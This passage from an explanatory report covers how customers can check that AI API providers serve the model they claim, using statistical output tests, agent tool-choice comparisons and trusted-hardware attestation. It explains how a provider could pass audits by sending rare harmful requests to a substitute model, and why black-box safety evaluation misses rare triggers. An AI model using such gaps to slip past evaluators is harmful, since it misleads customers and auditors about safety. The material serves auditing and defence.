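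Other researchers are looking for signals that system prompts affect less. *AgentProv* (2026) puts a model in a set of test situations and compares the tools it chooses with those chosen by a trusted reference. Moonshot's verifier also compares tool calls but scores agreement request by request, whereas AgentProv tests whether the whole pattern of choices fits the claimed model.

### What a pass allows

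If a tester knew that the total variation distance between two versions was at most *e*, they would know that the versions' refusal rates differed by at most *e*. The same limit would apply to the rate of any other behaviour that a reply either shows or doesn't, including behaviours that nobody had tested.

For a provider that sends a share *q* of its requests to a substitute at random, the distance can't exceed *q*. Let *P* be the original's rate of some behaviour and *R* the substitute's. The provider's rate is

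(1 − *q*) × *P* + *q* × *R* = *P* + *q* × (*R* − *P*),

and *R* − *P* is never more than 1. Suppose the original complies with 5% of harmful requests, the substitute complies with 60%, and 10% of requests go to the substitute. The provider then complies with 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%. The rise of 5.5 points is within the ten-point limit, but harmful replies have more than doubled. For a behaviour that should be rare, a limit of ten points is weak protection.

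None of the API tests gives a value for *e*. A pass means that the test found no significant difference, which doesn't show that the versions are the same. The two-sample test's *D* is also not a total variation distance, and it can be zero for two versions that differ. A tester can instead use the detection rate for a particular substitute. API-TAIL caught 10% substitution by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in almost every simulated audit, so a provider that passes is unlikely to be sending as much as 10% of similar requests to that model. For the old Qwen release on long replies, a pass is no evidence either way.

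Any such limit holds only for the kinds of prompts the tester sampled. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and the provider sends only those to the substitute. The provider then complies with 60% of harmful requests, although 99.9% of its traffic goes to the genuine model. An audit with 200 ordinary prompts has an 82% chance of containing no harmful requests. A router that sends short messages, or messages in a certain language, to a cheaper model would have a similar effect, even if the provider didn't intend it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyses the general problem, in which the inputs that trigger a behaviour are rarer in the evaluation than in actual use.

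Testers can reduce this risk by including the kinds of prompts they worry about. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, ran the two-sample test on two sets of harmful requests as well as on mathematics and science questions. It warns that a pass doesn't certify that a reseller is serving the model faithfully, because the test compares only the samples collected.

Counting harmful replies directly is also limited, because a small sample can't rule out a low rate. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no harmful replies in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, so a tester who sees none in 300 requests can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. A service that receives 100,000 such requests could still give up to about 1,000 harmful replies. Showing with the same confidence that the rate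 is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 requests with no harmful replies.

### What a failure means

A failed two-sample test shows that the text differs, not that the model is worse. Zhu and colleagues found a provider whose Mistral model failed the test every time. The provider's software was dropping the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every later character by one position and threw off the comparison. When they put the space back, the failure rate fell to 21%.

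Even a real change in the text is an unreliable guide to how much quality has changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin found that the distance *D* between pairs of versions accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the difference between their scores on a programming test. In some pairs, both versions almost always failed, but one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense, so their text was very different even though their scores were close.

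A difference can also be an improvement. A host that added a filter like DeepSeek's risk control system would be safer but would fail a sameness test on harmful requests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that a changed system prompt or sampling setting can look like a different model. After a failure, its method compares the replies with those of several candidate models to find the most likely substitute and estimate how many requests that substitute handles.

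After a failed check, the tester can run a paired test that compares the provider's replies with a local copy's on the behaviours that matter. If refusals are equivalent within the chosen margin, the original's refusal rate still applies to those prompts, even if other behaviours have changed. The original's results for behaviours outside the paired test can no longer be assumed to carry over.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

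Providers could prove what they are running instead of leaving customers to infer it from the model's output. Cryptographic proofs of each calculation exist but are far too slow. Gao, Liang and Guestrin cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model.

A faster method uses a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area of a processor that the machine's operator can't inspect or alter. The hardware measures the software that starts inside this area and signs a statement of the result, called an attestation. That software then calculates a short code from the weights, called a digest, which changes if any part of the file changes. The customer checks the signature and compares the digest with the published file's digest. Cai and colleagues consider this the most robust defence against substitution, though customers have to trust the hardware's manufacturer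 instead of the provider.

The protection need not slow the model much. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one GPU with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced output by less than 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second. With a single request, it reduced output by 15%, but commercial providers usually handle many requests at once.

An attestation's value depends on what it covers. A digest of the weights alone would not have revealed Kimi K2's faulty template or Ollama's repetition penalty. The system in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) checks the tokenizer and configuration files as well as the weights before vLLM can load the model. It also attests to the software and the commands that start it. Filters and routers outside the sealed area can still change what the customer receives.

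Attestation can also tie an evaluation to the exact model tested. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the evaluation inside the sealed area and including the model's digest in the signed result. When the provider serves users, the hardware would not load a model with a different digest. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for secret weights, so customers of a closed model could confirm that it is the one that received the published safety score.

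The 2025 design also lets a provider submit a quantized copy for evaluation and then serve the full model. This assumes that the copy's result is a valid approximation of the full model's. Attestation can establish where the copy came from, but checking whether the result holds for the full model requires comparing how the two behave.

Adoption is the main obstacle. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon sell the underlying technology but don't offer it through their main model APIs, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documents such a service. It estimates that providers could comply within two to three years if a regulator required it.
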